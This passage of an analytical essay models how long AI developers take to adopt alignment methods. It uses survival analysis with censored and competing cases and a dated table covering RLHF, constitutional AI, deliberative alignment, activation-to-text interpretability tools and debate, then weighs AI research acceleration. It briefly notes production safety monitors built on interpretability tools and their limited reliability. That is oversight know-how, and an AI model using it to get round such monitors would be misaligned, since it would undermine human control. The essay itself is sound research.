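The two worlds need different remedies. In the first, halving the wait would raise adoption at 17 years only from 29.9 to 30 percent, while doubling p would raise it to 60 percent. Researchers should therefore find out why developers reject most methods, and perhaps make the methods cheaper or ask governments to require them. In the second world, nothing can raise p, but halving the wait would raise adoption at 17 years from 50 to 75 percent. Shared code and engineers who can fit a method into a developer's systems would help more there than the first world's remedies.

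The formula assumes that a method developers will eventually adopt has the same chance of being adopted each year until they adopt it. That is doubtful for a method that needs several years of development before anyone could use it. A forecaster could add a delay before the curve starts, but a handful of cases would not be enough to estimate how long that delay should be.

A forecaster can't use either medical figure in the formula, because the 14 percent is a share of studies rather than treatments and the 17 years is not a median wait. Using both anyway would give an unfounded forecast that developers will have adopted 7 percent of methods after 17 years.

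### Methods that are still waiting

Any complete list of methods will include some that are not yet in use, which are censored cases. Leaving them out makes p equal to 100 percent, because every remaining method has been adopted. Counting them as failures makes p too low, because a method published last year has had little time to be adopted.

The better approach is to calculate how probable each record would be for given values of p and m. For a method that came into use after three years, this is the chance of adoption at about three years. For one still not in use after eight years, it is the chance of no adoption by then, 1 − F(8). The best estimates of p and m are the values that make the whole set of records most probable.

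Alper and colleagues plan to measure the medical lag by labeling each case according to whether its last date marks a recommendation or the end of observation. Their first sample contains only successes, so it doesn't need the label, but they included it so that others could reuse the method.

The same label can mark a competing event, one that makes the awaited event impossible. An alignment method designed for one kind of model may become useless when developers stop building that kind. Developers will not adopt it later, so treating it as censored would be a mistake. Suppose that of ten methods, five become obsolete in the first year and developers adopt one of the other five in the second. The ordinary Kaplan–Meier estimate would treat the five obsolete methods as if developers could still adopt them, and put adoption at 20 percent. The true share is 10 percent. Alper and colleagues list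 an alternative, the cumulative incidence function, which gives the correct figure.

### Five methods with dates

The developers' own papers and announcements provide enough information for a small table. Its intervals end at first production use because measuring to the other end points requires information that companies mostly keep private.

| Method | First public paper | First reported production use | Lag |
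|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | June 2017 | January or November 2022 | 4.6 or 5.5 years |
| Constitution-based training | December 2022 | March 2023 | 3 months |
| Deliberative alignment | December 20, 2024 | December 5, 2024 | Minus 15 days |
| Tools that put a model's internal activity into words | May 2026 | By December 2026 | At most 7 months |
| Debate between models | May 2018 | None known by December 2026 | More than 8.6 years (censored) |

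In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs, a second model is trained to predict which ones they prefer, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that the second rates highly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) introduced the modern version in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, testing it on simulated robots and video games. OpenAI later applied it to language models.

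The end date is hard to fix. On January 27, 2022, OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* that its InstructGPT models were now the default for customers, and presented human feedback as the technique behind them. The announcement also mentions an earlier version deployed in January 2021, but that version had learned only from examples written by people. OpenAI's later *Model index for researchers* indicates that even the January 2022 models learned from written examples and highly rated outputs, without reinforcement learning. The first model in that index to use the full method, with reinforcement learning, came out in November 2022, in the same week as ChatGPT.

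The start date matters just as much. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, appeared on March 4, 2022. Counting from that paper to the January announcement gives a lag of minus five weeks, while counting from 2017 to November 2022 gives five and a half years.

Unlike many other methods, this one also gave developers good commercial reasons to use it, whatever they thought about safety. OpenAI's labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. By the end of 2023, Anthropic, Meta and Google had also released models trained with human feedback.

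In constitution-based training, a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues described the method in *Constitutional AI* in December 2022, and their employer, Anthropic, released its first Claude model to the public the following March. Anthropic confirmed in May that Claude had been trained this way. Partner companies had been trying Claude before the release, so the true lag between publication and use is probably shorter than three months.

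In deliberative alignment, a model learns the text of its developer's safety rules and how to reason about them before it answers. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) was published 15 days after OpenAI released the full version of o1, which it had trained with the method. The lag from publication to use was therefore negative. This makes sense because OpenAI did not need the paper to persuade it, having decided to use the method before the public saw any evidence.

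The interpretability tools are the newest case. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in words and another copy to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the words must contain much of the information, though they may still mislead a reader. Anthropic used the tool to inspect Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing the model. A forum post, *Over eight months of progress in two*, dates that model to February 5, 2026, three months before the paper.

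Production use came after the pre-release inspection, and its exact date isn't public. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported on December 3 that tools for translating internal activity into text were forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. If these monitors were developed from the tool in the May paper, the lag from that paper to production was at most seven months. Interpretability is a much older field, so counting from its first papers would give a far longer lag.

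Debate is the only censored case in the table. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate*. Two models argue for different answers and a human judges between them, in the hope that exposing a false argument is easier than defending one. No developer appears to have announced using debate to train a model for customers, but one may have used it without saying so. Studies of medical guidelines don't have this difficulty, because guidelines are public.

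If only a few methods are ever adopted, but quickly, there is a 72 percent chance that a method has not yet reached production after 8.6 years. If every method is eventually adopted, but slowly, the chance is 70 percent. Debate's record therefore barely helps to decide between the two cases, even though they lead to very different forecasts. Debate's chance of reaching production in the next five years is about 2 percent in the first case and 18 percent in the second.

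### What the table leaves out

The median of the four completed lags is a few months. This can't fairly be compared with medicine's 17 years, which ends at half use rather than first use. If medicine's lags were also measured to first use, any treatment that doctors already prescribed before its landmark trial would have a lag of zero or less.

The list also favors methods that developers adopted, because those are better known and because looking back from successes leaves out the failures. Debate is the only unadopted method on the list, and it is there only because it is well known. The true share of alignment methods that reach production could be far below four in five, so the table can't be used to estimate p.

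A less obvious bias is that researchers at the companies that build the models helped invent all five methods. They could talk to the engineers who would use their work, and they had some control over when their papers came out. A method from a university has to get a company's attention first. The three shortest lags may mostly reflect how soon companies publish methods they have already decided to use. Debate also came from OpenAI, so being invented at such a company does not guarantee uptake.

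Recent changes in research priorities could shorten the recorded lags further. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team now favors work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar shift at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse engineering of models toward solving practical problems. If researchers start fewer projects that might take a decade, the average lag will fall even if developers are no quicker to adopt new methods. Some useful methods may never be invented as a result, and the recorded lags would not reflect that loss.

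A better study would start with every alignment method published in, say, 2022, including those from universities, and check each year which ones developers had put into use. Researchers would have to fix the list before looking at the outcomes. Company secrecy would still hide some adoptions, so the study would give only a minimum for p, but it would be the first real estimate.

### Calendar years and the pace of research

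Doctors in 1997 were treating much the same heart attacks as doctors in 1982, though with better equipment, so it made sense to measure their delay in years. AI models change much faster. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, estimates that since October 2025 Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

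The estimated speed-up is uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Some speed-up is still likely, and it may not be the first. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its index of model abilities began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024.

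The speed-up matters because an alignment method is meant to be in place before models can do serious harm. If that point is five years away at the old pace of progress, doubling the pace leaves developers only two and a half years. If adoption doesn't also speed up, the share of methods they adopt in time falls from 25 to 17 percent in the first of the two imagined worlds, and from 18 to 10 percent in the second.

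AI may also speed up alignment research, but probably not every part of adoption. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backward from METR's figure to estimate how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. Progress comes partly from larger training runs, so doubling it through better algorithms alone would require finding them two to three times as fast. Experiments also need computing power, which AI assistance does not supply, so the researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Good ideas also get harder to find, and she settles on a factor of about 10. She calls this very uncertain, although informal reports from Anthropic staff suggest a factor of about 12.

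By her account, researchers who work ten times as fast produce results only two or three times as fast. A hypothetical example shows how this could affect an adoption lag. A method used to take four years to adopt, with three spent on research and one on management decisions, legal review and a new training run. Now the research gets faster but the other steps don't, and models improve at twice the old pace.

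| Speed of the research | Calendar lag | Progress in models during the lag, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 4 years | 8 |
| Twice as fast | 2.5 years | 5 |
| Three times as fast | 2 years | 4 |

Before the acceleration, models would have advanced by four years' worth of progress by the time the method arrived. Alignment research has to become three times as fast to return to that position. If its speed only doubles, as the speed of model progress does, the calendar lag falls by more than a third, but the models the method is supposed to control will have advanced further by the time it arrives.

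Published evidence also goes out of date sooner. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications of studies comparing language models. The typical model had been out for 474 days, almost 16 months, when the study appeared online. For studies published in 2026, the figure was 531 days. *Over eight months of progress in two* counts only two months between Claude Opus 4.6 and its much stronger successor, Mythos Preview. A developer could reasonably ask whether a method that worked on last year's model will work on the next one, and each retest delays adoption further.

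Calendar years are still worth recording, because laws, budgets and management decisions follow the calendar. But a forecaster should also record how capable models were when a method appeared and when it came into use. The number of new models released in between would help too, since a training method normally has to wait for the next training run, while a developer can switch on a monitor at any time. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly report the share of their AI research that AI performs. If several companies did so, forecasters could test whether adoption lags shrink as that share grows.
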